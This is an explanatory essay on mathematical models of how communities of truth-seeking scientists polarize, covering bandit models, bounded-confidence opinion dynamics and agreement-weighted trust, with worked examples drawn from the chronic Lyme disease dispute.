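# Trust by agreement and lasting polarization in models of scientific communities, applied to the dispute over AI risk

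## Why is it puzzling that truth-seeking scientists stay divided?

Network epistemology uses mathematical and computer models to study how groups learn when their members share evidence or opinions along a network, which is the pattern of who hears from whom. The members, called agents, are simulated learners, each with a fixed rule for changing its mind. Zollman (2025) argues in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the field is interesting largely because a group might go wrong through the way its members influence one another, even when no member reasons badly.

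A community can go wrong by polarizing, which means that parts of it settle into opposing beliefs on a question of fact and keep them despite continued exchange. This is easy to explain when some members are dishonest or care more about a cause than about the answer, but much harder to explain among researchers who want the truth and share their data. Yet such divisions seem to occur in medicine, for example, and among the experts who disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity.

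### The dispute over chronic Lyme disease

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) set out to explain a medical dispute over Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks pass to people. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the disease in the mid-1970s among patients in and around Lyme, Connecticut, and antibiotics worked well against it. In the early 1990s, Steere began to worry that doctors were diagnosing Lyme when they could not otherwise explain a patient's illness, and were giving some of these patients harmful and unnecessary courses of antibiotics. He argued for stricter diagnosis and got death threats from patients.

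Two medical societies now represent the two sides. According to *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article critical of that society, the society holds that short courses of antibiotics cure Lyme and that the infection rarely or never persists afterwards. The International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society holds that the infection may persist in many patients, who then need prolonged treatment. Most physicians take the first view and attribute the lingering pain, exhaustion and "brain fog" to damage left by the infection or to other poorly understood illnesses such as fibromyalgia.

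Both sides see patients with these symptoms and can read the same journals, and nearly all of them seem to want their patients to get better. Believers in chronic Lyme cite experiments in which macaques still tested positive after intense antibiotic treatment, while the majority cite randomized trials in which long courses of antibiotics did not help patients. O'Connor and Weatherall were struck by how little each side thinks of the other's evidence. Establishment physicians regard the "Lyme-literate" doctors as quacks and give little weight to their clinical experience or even their published studies. The Lyme-literate doctors think that industry influences Steere and like-minded researchers, and that their science is biased as a result.

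The two positions do not have equal support. The US National Academies, in *Charting a Path Toward New Treatments for Lyme Infection-Associated Chronic Illnesses* (2025), found only five randomized, controlled and blinded trials of any treatment for the lingering symptoms. All five tested extended antibiotics and gave no consistent evidence of a lasting benefit. But the committee also wrote that whether some other use of antibiotics could help "remains a point of scientific debate", and it listed persistent infection among several unconfirmed possible causes. Since the evidence leans against extended antibiotics but leaves the cause open, one would expect honest people to disagree for a while and then settle.

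The dispute over chronic Lyme disease has not been settled. In May 2026 the US health department announced a Lyme plan. Cara (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science* that the plan rests partly on the idea that Lyme routinely causes chronic infections which most doctors ignore. The physician Adam Gaffney called the plan "yet another love letter to medical pseudoscience and conspiracism".

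The Lyme dispute is a motivating example here, not a test of any theory. O'Connor and Weatherall did not measure how much either camp discounts the other's studies. The camps may also rely on different kinds of study to begin with, even if both have access to the same evidence. *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms* (Susnjak, Brehme and colleagues, 2026) examined this pattern in abstracts from 2000 to 2024.

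### Degrees of belief, and what counts as a split

To say why the division is puzzling, one needs a standard for how beliefs ought to respond to evidence. The models take theirs from probability theory. An agent's credence in a claim is its degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayes' rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

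The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the credence that H is true divided by the credence that it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

Suppose a researcher has credence 0.66 that a new treatment beats the old one. The odds are 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. An experiment then gives a slightly disappointing result, one that had probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.4/0.6, lowers them to about 1.29, a credence of 0.564, so the researcher still favours the new treatment but with less confidence.

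Real evidence is often weaker than that. In a Dutch study described by the National Academies, 27.2 percent of 1,135 treated Lyme patients had fatigue, pain or cognitive trouble lasting at least six months, as did 21.2 percent of healthy people in a comparison group. Lingering symptoms are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely in people who have had Lyme as in people who have not, so a doctor who meets a patient with these symptoms learns rather little about the cause.

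The likelihood ratio does not depend on the credence one starts with, so two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis will multiply their odds by the same number, however far apart they start. Their credences move in the same direction, and with enough evidence they become nearly equal.

"Polarization" has other meanings in the literature, and O'Connor and Weatherall set two of them aside. Psychologists use "belief polarization" for cases where two people with opposing views receive identical evidence and each grows more confident in their own view. For example, a believer and a doubter might read the same Lyme trial and both come away more confident. Group polarization happens when like-minded people talk among themselves and end up more extreme than any of them was at the start. Both may occur on the way to a lasting split, but a community can split without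 either one if some members stop changing their beliefs before they agree with the rest.

### A model in which scientists always come to agree

The standard model of scientists who learn from each other's experiments comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who published it in 1998. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted it to science in 2007. It is called a bandit model, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, because the agents choose between two machines with different chances of paying out.

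In O'Connor and Weatherall's version, option A is a treatment that all agents know succeeds half the time. Option B is a new treatment that is slightly better, but the agents know only that its probability of success is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each agent starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, agents with a credence below 0.5 use A and the others use B. Each agent tries its chosen option a fixed number of times and shares the number of successes with its neighbours on the network. All agents then update by Bayes' rule on all the results they have seen.

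Agents learn nothing from trials of A because they already know its success rate. Each success with B multiplies an agent's odds that B is better by (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε), and each failure divides them by the same number. With ε = 0.1, that number is 1.5, so six successes and four failures multiply the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. B succeeds 60 percent of the time in this example, but chance can still mislead an agent, because about one in six batches of ten trials will contain more failures than successes.

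When every agent sees every result, they all multiply their odds by the same number in each round, so their order from most doubtful to most hopeful never changes. Whether the community learns that B is better therefore depends on its most hopeful member. As long as that agent's credence stays at 0.5 or above, somebody is testing B, and the results on average favour B. Even an agent with a starting credence of 0.01 needs only twelve more successes than failures to cross 0.5, and a single colleague running ten trials a round will produce that surplus in about six rounds on average. The odds keep rising after that, and everyone ends up nearly certain that B is better.

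The other possible ending is a shared mistake. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers, whose credences that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two more hopeful researchers try it. The treatment is in fact better, but both get the mildly disappointing result described above, with likelihoods 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When the four pool their results, each researcher's odds are multiplied by two thirds twice, and the credences drop to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since all are now below one half, nobody tries the new treatment again, and nobody finds out that they were wrong. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard about the colleague's result, their credence would have been 0.564 and they would have kept testing.

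Zollman ran the full model 10,000 times for each of several networks. Every population ended with either all the agents using A or all of them having a credence above 0.9999 that B was better. Sparser networks settled on A, the worse option, less often because they reached agreement more slowly, but *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) showed that this benefit disappears under other settings of the model. The model can thus explain why a whole profession keeps using an inferior treatment, but it cannot explain a profession in which half use A and half use B after each half has seen all the other's data.

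The model fits the Lyme dispute only loosely. In the model, a doubter never tests B, whereas the majority's case against long antibiotic courses rests on trials of that treatment. But this makes the lasting division more puzzling, because more informative evidence is circulating than the model assumes.

### Models in which opinions splinter

Lasting disagreement puzzled modellers long before anyone simulated scientists. The earliest models, from the 1950s onwards, left out evidence. Each agent's opinion is a number, and in each round every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everybody's. If the weights stay fixed and the lines of influence overlap enough, the group always reaches a consensus. People who talk to each other do tend to become more alike in their views, but the models don't explain why some communities stay divided. R. P. Abelson reviewed such models in 1964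 and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get two camps out of them.

Hegselmann and Krause gave an influential answer in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002). They studied agents who listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. Opinions lie between 0 and 1. In each round, an agent averages its own opinion with all others that differ from it by no more than a confidence bound, and ignores the rest. This bound is also customarily written ε, but it is unrelated to the ε in the bandit model.

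Six agents are enough to show what follows. They start evenly spaced from 0 to 1 with a confidence bound of 0.2, so each agent's nearest neighbours are just close enough for it to hear.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
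| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The outermost agents have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards, and for four rounds the whole group seems to be converging. But by then agent 1 has come within the bound of agent 3, which now has two neighbours below it and only one above, so it moves down. Agent 4 moves up for the mirror-image reason. The gap between agents 3 and 4 widens to 0.24, which is more than the bound, so the two halves can no longer influence each other. Hegselmann and Krause proved that once such a gap opens, it never closes.

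With 625 agents and random starting opinions, a bound of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions in one of their runs. A bound of 0.15 left two camps, and a bound of 0.25 gave consensus. Hegselmann (2023) later reported in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* that the original analysis had missed wild jumps between outcomes, including cases in which a group that agrees under one bound splits under a larger one. These cases don't change the main result that a group can split permanently if influence depends on similarity.

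We can't yet draw conclusions about science from this, because the model contains nothing for the agents to be right or wrong about. As Hegselmann (2022) put it in *Two-armed bandits versus Carnapian truth seekers and epistemic free riders*, no signal from the external world enters the exchange. The agents made any observations of the world before the discussion began.

### Adding the truth brings consensus back

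Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, therefore gave the opinion space a true value, T, and let agents feel some attraction to it. An agent's new opinion is now a mixture, with a small weight α on the truth and the remaining weight on the average of the opinions within its confidence bound:

new opinion = α × T + (1 − α) × (average of nearby opinions)

The attraction represents how experiments and observations move a person towards the right answer. If every agent has some attraction to the truth, however weak, the whole group reaches a consensus on the truth, even when agents have a strong habit of listening to their own camp. This result requires only rather weak conditions on how the agents influence one another.

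The reason is simple when all agents have the same α. If the opinion furthest from the truth is at distance D, no average of the group's opinions can be further away than D, so after the next round nobody can be further away than (1 − α) × D. The largest error shrinks at least this much every round, no matter who listens to whom. Even with α at only 0.01, an error of 1 falls below 0.01 within 500 rounds. Camps that stop listening to each other entirely still end up agreeing, because each converges on the truth on its own.

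Splits can survive in this model only if some agents have no attraction to the truth. Even then, *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves that, under mild assumptions, all the truth seekers converge on the truth however many other agents distract them. Much depends on how a modeller represents the pull of the truth. *Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source* compares two ways of doing so, and in the one that restricts access to the truth more, a larger share of truth seekers barely improves the group's convergence. Still, the 2006 result seems to rule out a lasting split in a community made up wholly of researchers, and the Lyme dispute appears to be such a split.

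O'Connor and Weatherall conclude that the model does not capture scientific polarization, largely because it assumes that agents can never give up on a theory that may be true. In every round, each agent gets a separate pull toward the truth, whatever it believes or does. Evidence seldom arrives that way. For example, a physician who thinks long courses of antibiotics are useless will not prescribe them, and will learn how they turn out mostly from people who do.

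In the bandit model, an agent who doubts B learns about it only from others. The model also assumes that agents believe any result they hear as fully as if they had run the trial themselves. O'Connor and Weatherall dropped this assumption by letting agents treat a colleague's data as less certain the further the colleague's beliefs are from their own.

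## How does distrust of those who disagree split a community for good?

O'Connor and Weatherall added agreement-weighted trust to the bandit model, so that agents discount a colleague's results more when their beliefs are further apart. The rest of the model is unchanged. B is still slightly better than A, only agents who favour B try it, everyone reports honestly, and agents are certain of their own results. With this one change, the model produces communities that stay divided.

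To see the reason for the change, suppose Ian tells Jill that he tried B on ten patients and seven recovered. Jill was not there, so she has to judge how reliable Ian is. Her best guide is her own opinion of the matters he has studied. If his view of B is far from hers, she will think he has already made a mistake somewhere, which gives her some reason to doubt his data too.

### Updating on a report that may be wrong

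Bayes' rule tells Jill what to believe once she is certain of the evidence. For evidence she is unsure of, O'Connor and Weatherall use Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jill works out what she would believe if Ian's result were real and what she would believe if it were not. She then averages the two, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is:

P_f(H) = P_i(H given E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H given not-E) × P_f(not-E)

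H is the hypothesis that B is better, and E is the result Ian reports. The subscript i marks Jill's initial credences, before she hears from Ian, and f marks her final ones. If she trusts Ian completely, P_f(E) is 1, the second term vanishes, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. If his report doesn't change her credence in E, her credence in H doesn't change either.

Jill has an initial credence in E because she can calculate how probable such a result is. Suppose B cures 60 percent of patients if it is the better treatment and 40 percent if it is the worse one. The probability of exactly seven recoveries in ten is 0.215 if B is better and 0.042 if worse. If Jill's credence that B is better is 0.3, her P_i(E) is 0.3 × 0.215 + 0.7 × 0.042, or about 0.094.

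Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ignorance in Social Networks* that Jeffrey's rule does not determine P_f(E). A modeller has to add a rule that does, and different rules produce very different communities. In *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) set P_f(E) equal to the known share of reliable reporters in the community, so an agent is equally wary of those who agree with it and those who don't. O'Connor and Weatherall instead made P_f(E) depend on agreement, which causes the splits.

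### The trust rule

Their main rule is:

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P_i(E))

Here d is the distance between the two agents' credences in H, so it lies between 0 and 1. The mistrust multiplier, m, sets how fast trust falls as that distance grows. The expression min(1, d × m) means the smaller of 1 and d × m.

When two agents agree exactly, d is 0 and P_f(E) is 1, so the listener treats the report as certain. Agents are always at distance 0 from themselves, so they fully trust their own data. As the distance grows, P_f(E) falls in a straight line until d × m reaches 1. At that point P_f(E) equals P_i(E), the listener's credence before the report, so the report has no effect. The "min" keeps P_f(E) at that value for all greater distances.

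Some algebra gives a simpler way to see what the rule does. As long as d × m is at most 1, the rule says that P_f(E) is (1 − d × m) + d × m × P_i(E), and that P_f(not-E) is d × m × P_i(not-E). Put these into Jeffrey's formula and collect the terms that contain d × m. They add up to d × m times the old credence in H, because averaging P_i(H given E) and P_i(H given not-E) with their initial weights just returns P_i(H). The result is:

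new credence = (d × m) × old credence + (1 − d × m) × credence after a full Bayesian update

If d × m is 0.6, the listener moves 40 percent as far as a fully trusting listener would. In *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, Zack Davis used this formula to reprogram a later model by O'Connor and Weatherall, interpreting d × m as the probability that the colleague made the result up. The formula is the same as O'Connor and Weatherall's rule, though Davis thought it was a simplification.

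Agents stop trusting each other when their credences differ by 1/m or more. Believers in B tend to become nearly certain as their data accumulate, and a fully certain believer cannot influence anyone whose credence in B is 1 − 1/m or lower.

| Mistrust multiplier (m) | Distance at which trust runs out | Credences that a fully certain believer cannot influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | None above 0 |
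| 1.1 | 0.91 | Up to 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | Up to 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Up to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | Up to 0.67 |

When m is 1.1, a believer who is completely certain can influence everyone except extreme sceptics, but when m is 2, that believer has no influence on anyone who favours A. O'Connor and Weatherall used no values above 3 in their main simulations because larger values made little further difference.

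The rule makes two assumptions that real communities may not meet. The first is that each agent knows exactly how confident every colleague is, although *Ignorance in Social Networks* notes that people may find differences in confidence hard to determine. The second is that trust depends on a single belief, whereas a sequel by O'Connor and Weatherall, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), bases it on several.

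### One optimist and two sceptics

An example with m = 2 shows how the rule separates people who start fairly close together. Ian has a credence of 0.6 that B is better, so he tries it. Jill starts at 0.3 and a third researcher, Lena, at 0.2, so both use A. Suppose for now that Jill and Lena hear only from Ian. In each round he treats ten patients with B, and seven recover.

With B's success rate at 60 percent, each surplus success again multiplies the odds by 1.5. Seven successes and three failures give a surplus of four, so they multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. Ian's odds rise from 1.5 to 7.59, a credence of 0.884.

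Jill would rise from 0.3 to 0.685 if she trusted Ian fully. But her credence is 0.3 away from his, so d × m is 0.6 and her new credence is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.685, or 0.454. She has moved towards B, but Ian has moved further, and the distance between them has grown to 0.43. When he reports another seven successes, d × m is therefore 0.86. A full update would take her to 0.808, but the discounted one takes her to 0.503, which is just enough for her to start trying B herself. She trusts her own results completely, and because B really is better, they will probably convince her of it, though one batch of patients with bad results could still change her mind back.

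If Lena trusted Ian fully, his first report alone would raise her from 0.2 to 0.559 and win her over. But she is 0.4 away from him, so d × m is 0.8 and she rises only to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.559, or 0.272. Ian is now at 0.884, which puts them 0.612 apart. That makes d × m 1.22, so she ignores him from then on.

| | Ian | Jill | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| After Ian's first report | 0.884 | 0.454 | 0.272 |
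| After Ian's second report | 0.975 | 0.503 | 0.272 |

Lena has become less sceptical of B, but Ian's results can never influence her again. Nothing he reported counted against B, and she never updated in the wrong direction. She stopped trusting his evidence because the same result raised his confidence in B much more than hers, which left their beliefs too far apart.

A difference of one percentage point in starting opinion can decide whether a researcher ends up testing the better treatment, as Jill does, or doubting it for good, as Lena does. A sceptic who starts at 0.29 instead of 0.3 reaches 0.474 after Ian's second report, when Ian is at 0.975. They are then 0.501 apart, just over the limit of 0.5, so the sceptic ignores all of Ian's later reports.

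Discounting limits how far any single report can move a listener, however strong the evidence. If Ian's first result had been conclusive, Lena would have given it a weight of 0.2 and moved to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.36. Ian would have become certain, leaving him 0.64 away from her. Conclusive evidence from Ian could have won over a sceptic who started at 0.27, but not one who started below about 0.26.

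Lena's prospects are better if she can also hear from Jill. By the third round Jill is trying B, and at 0.503 she is only 0.23 away from Lena. If seven of Jill's ten patients recover, Lena rises to 0.477, and a second result like that takes her past 0.5. Someone with a middling opinion can pass on evidence that a sceptic would not accept from an enthusiast, but Jill can do this only for a short time, because her own results are turning her into an enthusiast. O'Connor and Weatherall's suggestion that a neutral group review the Lyme evidence relies on the same idea.

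### Why the split lasts

The truth seekers in Hegselmann and Krause's model are drawn towards the truth whatever others believe, but Lena isn't. She can learn about B only from people who are trying it, and she doesn't trust them.

Ian is also unlikely to move back towards her. He keeps collecting data that favour B on average, so his credence approaches 1. Once a believer's credence is above 0.99, a run of bad luck long enough to bring it back down is extremely unlikely. Both sides are then stable, because the believers keep seeing plenty of evidence that confirms their view, while the sceptics hear the same reports and give them no weight.

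O'Connor and Weatherall note that one can also treat distance in belief as a weight on each line of communication. Zollman likewise describes the model's changing distrust as a kind of evolving network. On this view, everyone starts out connected to everyone else, and some connections weaken until nothing passes along them.

### What the simulations found

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents with random starting credences. Every agent heard every result, so a split could not result from one camp missing the other's data. They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, the number of trials per agent in each round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

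A run ended in true consensus if all credences rose above 0.99, and in false consensus if all fell below 0.5. It ended in polarization if some agents were above 0.99 and all the others were at 0.5 or lower and too far from the believers to be influenced by them. The sceptics did not have to agree with one another. In this version of the model, they end up at various low credences because each keeps the credence it had when it stopped listening to the believers.

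Over all settings, 50 percent of runs ended in polarization, 40 percent in true consensus and 10 percent in false consensus. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that these values "should not be taken too seriously" because they depend on which settings are included. For example, the totals include runs with m at 1 or below, where no split can last, so polarization must have been more common than 50 percent in the remaining runs. The comparison with m = 0 is more informative, since every run ends in consensus when there is no distrust and lasting splits become routine once there is enough of it.

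The 50 percent figure also depends on the definition of polarization, which counts a community of twenty as polarized even if nineteen members are certain that B is better and one holds out. O'Connor and Weatherall preferred this to setting an arbitrary minimum size for a camp, but a lone dissenter is very different from the two organized medical societies in the Lyme dispute.

This matters most for the effect of group size. Larger communities polarized slightly more often because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one person who stably disagrees. With random starting credences, the chance that at least one person starts below 0.1 is 19 percent in a group of two and 88 percent in a group of twenty. So the result does not show that larger communities are more likely to split into sizeable camps.

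The mistrust multiplier had a much stronger effect. As m rose, polarization became more frequent and the sceptical camp grew. Weatherall (2025), in *Polarization and Factionalization*, a set of lecture slides on these models, explains that m determines how low a sceptic's credence must be for the split to be stable. At m = 1.1 only the most extreme sceptics remain unconvinced, while at m = 2 anyone who still favours A when the believers become certain will favour it permanently.

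Making B more clearly superior reduced polarization somewhat. Strong results raise people's credences quickly, so more of the sceptics come to favour B before they stop listening to its supporters. But once m was high enough, almost all runs ended in polarization even when B was obviously better. This is partly because a listener who gives almost no weight to the people running the experiments will barely change her credence, however good the experiments are. The same limit on what a single report can do kept Lena at 0.36 even when the evidence was conclusive.

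*Ignorance in Social Networks* partially checks these findings. Ball and colleagues ran their own simulations of the model and report that communities with m above 1 were more likely to remain ignorant in the long run than those in Zollman's original model with the same settings. They count both false consensus and polarization as ignorance.

### How distrust affects the accuracy of beliefs

B is always the better treatment in the model, so every agent who ends up favouring A has a false belief. O'Connor and Weatherall found that the average share of such agents rose with m. Stronger distrust of those who disagree therefore leaves more agents using the worse treatment for good.

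This result depends on distrust being unrelated to how reliable people are. All the agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model run their trials competently and report them truthfully, so a listener who discounts a report throws away good information. Weatherall's slides list this assumption as a major limitation of the models and add that it can be good to mistrust unreliable colleagues. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* finds a benefit from a different kind of caution. Some agents in its simulations gave false reports, and the rest knew how common such agents were but not who they were. Communities that discounted all reports accordingly made fewer errors than communities that believed everything, though they took longer to reach the truth.

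### When distrust turns into disbelief

So far the worst that can happen to a report is that the listener ignores it. O'Connor and Weatherall also studied a version in which an agent can take a report from a distrusted colleague as a reason to believe the opposite, which they call anti-updating. The rule is almost the same as before:

P_f(E) = 1 − d × m × (1 − P_i(E)), or 0 if that number is negative

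Because d × m can now exceed 1, P_f(E) can fall below P_i(E). Jill then considers a result less likely after Ian reports it than she did before, just because the report came from him. This might make sense if she suspected him of trying to mislead her.

After Ian's first report, Lena's credence is 0.272 and his is 0.884, so d × m is 1.22. Her P_i(E) for another seven successes is about 0.089, and the formula gives a number just below zero, which the rule replaces with 0. She is now certain that Ian did not get seven successes. Since seven successes would have favoured B, she lowers her credence to 0.234. Every further report of this kind reduces her odds by about 18 percent, and after nineteen of them her credence is below 0.01.

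If Lena only ignores Ian, her credence stays at 0.272, and a colleague with a moderate view of B could still influence her. With anti-updating, she moves away from the moderates as well. All the sceptics in a polarized community then end up below 0.01, instead of settling at various low credences. The believers end up above 0.99, and both groups become ever less likely to leave these ranges.

Anti-updating made polarization slightly more common and generally increased the share of agents with false beliefs, and these effects grew with m. Some agents who might have come to accept the true belief in the ignoring version did not do so in this one, because reports from the most confident believers lowered their confidence in it by more than encouraging results from moderates raised it. In a few cases, mostly small communities in which chance plays a large part, the anti-updating agents did slightly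 better on average.

O'Connor and Weatherall cite a 2016 study by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky as evidence that people sometimes react like this. In the study, some conservatives became more doubtful about climate change after learning of the scientific consensus. Weatherall's slides relate anti-updating to the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct. But the main result does not depend on such reactions, because communities split permanently even if the sceptics only stop listening.

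### What happens if some trust remains

If m is 1 or less, no split can last. Credences never reach 0 or 1, so d is always below 1, and d × m is too. Every report therefore influences every listener at least a little. As long as someone is testing B, the reports favour B on average, and the sceptics' credences drift upwards. If m were 1, Lena's credence would reach 0.415 after Ian's first report and 0.610 after his second. The community can still end in false consensus if everybody stops trying B.

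The drift can be very slow, though. If a believer at 0.999 reports seven successes in ten, a listener at 0.01 who trusted the report would rise to 0.049. A sceptic at 0.01, again with m = 1, gives the report a weight of 0.011 and rises to about 0.0104.

Distrust can also drive people apart before they come together. Suppose a researcher at 0.55 tries B on ten patients and only three recover, while in the same round a colleague at 0.9 sees seven out of ten recover. In a fully trusting community the two results cancel out, and neither researcher changes their mind. With m = 1, each gives full weight to their own result and 65 percent weight to the other's. If each updates on their own result first, and measures the distance between their beliefs at the start of the round, the first researcher falls to 0.43 and the second rises to 0.93. The exact figures depend on the order in which they take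 the results, which is a common objection to the rule. Both researchers learned from the same twenty patients but moved in opposite directions, which psychologists call belief polarization. The first researcher now stops trying B, and the two trust each other less than before.

O'Connor and Weatherall measured the delay in communities of six agents, with B succeeding 55 percent of the time. Setting m to 1 instead of 0 made consensus take two to three times as long on average. For part of that time, some agents may have credences above 0.99 while others are below 0.5. An observer who saw the community only then could not tell from the credences alone that the division was temporary.

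Ball and colleagues confirmed the delay in larger communities. Communities of 16 or 64 agents that eventually agreed on B took 2.4 to 4.2 times as many rounds with m at 1 as with full trust. In one setting with 16 agents and a B that was barely better, the average rose from 5,121 rounds to 14,649. They also replaced d in the rule with its square or its square root. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so agents discount less, and agreement took only 1.2 to 1.9 times as many rounds as with full trust. Taking the square root makes agents discount more, and agreement took roughly four to nine times as many rounds in seven of the eight settings and far more in the eighth.

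The straight-line rule is arbitrary, as O'Connor and Weatherall admit, so they repeated their simulations with several other functions. In one, trust decays exponentially with distance. In another, it follows an S-shaped curve, staying high for small disagreements, dropping steeply around a distance of one half and then levelling off. The results were similar as long as P_f(E) was no higher than P_i(E) beyond some distance, so that people further apart than that had no positive influence on each other.

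Giving like-minded colleagues extra weight is therefore not enough to cause a lasting split. In the model, sceptics who take even slight notice of what believers report eventually come to agree with them. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a function in which trust drops steeply as beliefs move apart, without ever reaching zero. Splits were then not strictly stable, but consensus took so much longer that they consider polarization "effectively stable" in such cases too.

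## What happens when agents learn whom to trust by Bayes' rule?

O'Connor and Weatherall gave their agents a fixed formula for trust. But an agent could instead work out how far to trust a source from what the source reports, using Bayes' rule as it does for everything else. Someone who hears a stranger insist that the Earth is flat will probably trust the stranger less, and Bayes' rule supports that reaction. Agents who infer their distrust this way might also end up divided, but that depends heavily on what kinds of unreliable source they consider possible.

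### What a report reveals about its source

Suppose a hospital that Ian and Lena know nothing about announces that treatment B is worse than A. Both think the hospital is equally likely to be competent, in which case its verdicts are right 90 percent of the time, or incompetent, in which case they are right half the time. Ian's credence that B is better is by now 0.9, and Lena's is 0.1.

Ian thinks a competent hospital would give this verdict with a probability of only 0.18. That is 0.9 × 0.1 for the case where B is better and the hospital gets it wrong, plus 0.1 × 0.9 for the case where B is worse and the hospital gets it right. An incompetent hospital would give the same verdict with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, his probability that the hospital is competent falls from 50 percent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or 26 percent. Lena thinks a competent hospital would give this verdict with probability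 0.82, so her probability that the hospital is competent rises from 50 to 62 percent.

Ian and Lena now disagree about the hospital, although they started with the same opinion of it and heard the same verdict. As in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, each trusts a source more if it agrees with them. But their views of the treatment move in the same direction. The verdict has probability 0.3 if B is better and 0.7 if B is worse, averaged over the two kinds of hospital, so both multiply their odds that B is better by 3/7. Ian's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.79 and Lena's from 0.1 to 0.05.

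Ian's distrust need not last either. If the hospital runs three more trials and reaches the same verdict each time, his credence falls to 0.69, then 0.57, then 0.44. His estimate of the chance that the hospital is competent stays at 26 percent after the second verdict, then rises to 37 percent after the third and 51 percent after the fourth, because an incompetent hospital, whose verdicts are like coin tosses, would seldom reach the same one four times in a row.

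Bayes' rule supports only part of O'Connor and Weatherall's trust rule. It gives agents grounds to discount a source that disagrees with them, but not to ignore the source completely. If the worst a source can do is guess, and an agent sees some chance that this one does better, its reports keep some influence. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, that is enough to rule out a permanent split.

### Two sources that contradict each other

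Two sources that contradict each other can move two listeners in opposite directions, although one such source cannot. Suppose a northern hospital reports that B is better and a southern hospital reports that it is worse. Alice gives the northern hospital an 80 percent chance of being competent and the southern one 20 percent, while Bob does the reverse. Alice then expects the northern hospital to be right 82 percent of the time and the southern one 58 percent. Together, the two reports multiply her odds that B is better by (0.82/0.18) × (0.42/0.58), or about 3.3, and divide Bob's by the same number. If both began with a probability of 0.5 that B is better, Alice is now at 0.77 and Bob is at 0.23.

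They did not need to disagree about the treatment beforehand. If a guessing hospital is equally likely to give either verdict, which way a listener moves depends only on which hospital they trust more. Two listeners who trust the same hospital more move the same way, and a listener who trusts both equally does not move.

This mechanism also doesn't always move people's beliefs further apart. If Alice had started at 0.3 and Bob at 0.7, the same reports would have taken them to 0.59 and 0.41, which are closer together. If we draw everyone's trust in each hospital at random, two people will rank the hospitals in opposite orders half of the time. In half of those cases, the person who was more confident in B becomes more confident and the other becomes less confident, so the pair moves apart in a quarter of all cases.

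More reports would usually end the disagreement. If the southern hospital is guessing, its verdicts will soon be mixed and Bob will notice. But if each hospital keeps repeating its own verdict, Alice's credence climbs towards 0.94 and Bob's falls towards 0.06, and further reports will not bring them together. Each has to suppose that the hospital the other trusts produced a long run of identical verdicts by luck. The run is equally improbable on both accounts, so their credences still depend on which hospital they trusted at first.

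### Sources that are wrong more often than right

Listeners' beliefs can diverge much more easily if they think a source might be systematically wrong. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of a measuring instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. Similarly, a laboratory that had swapped the labels on its treatment and control groups would usually report that the better treatment was the worse one. A listener can still learn from such a source by reversing its reports.

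Suppose that a laboratory is either right 90 percent of the time or, because of swapped labels, wrong 90 percent of the time. Ian thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is the accurate kind, so he expects it to be right 34 percent of the time. Lena puts the chance at 70 percent and expects it to be right 66 percent of the time. The laboratory announces that B is worse. Lena treats this as evidence against B, and her probability that B is better falls from 0.1 to 0.054. Ian expects the laboratory to be wrong more often than right, so he treats the same announcement as evidence for B, and his probability rises from 0.9 to 0.946.

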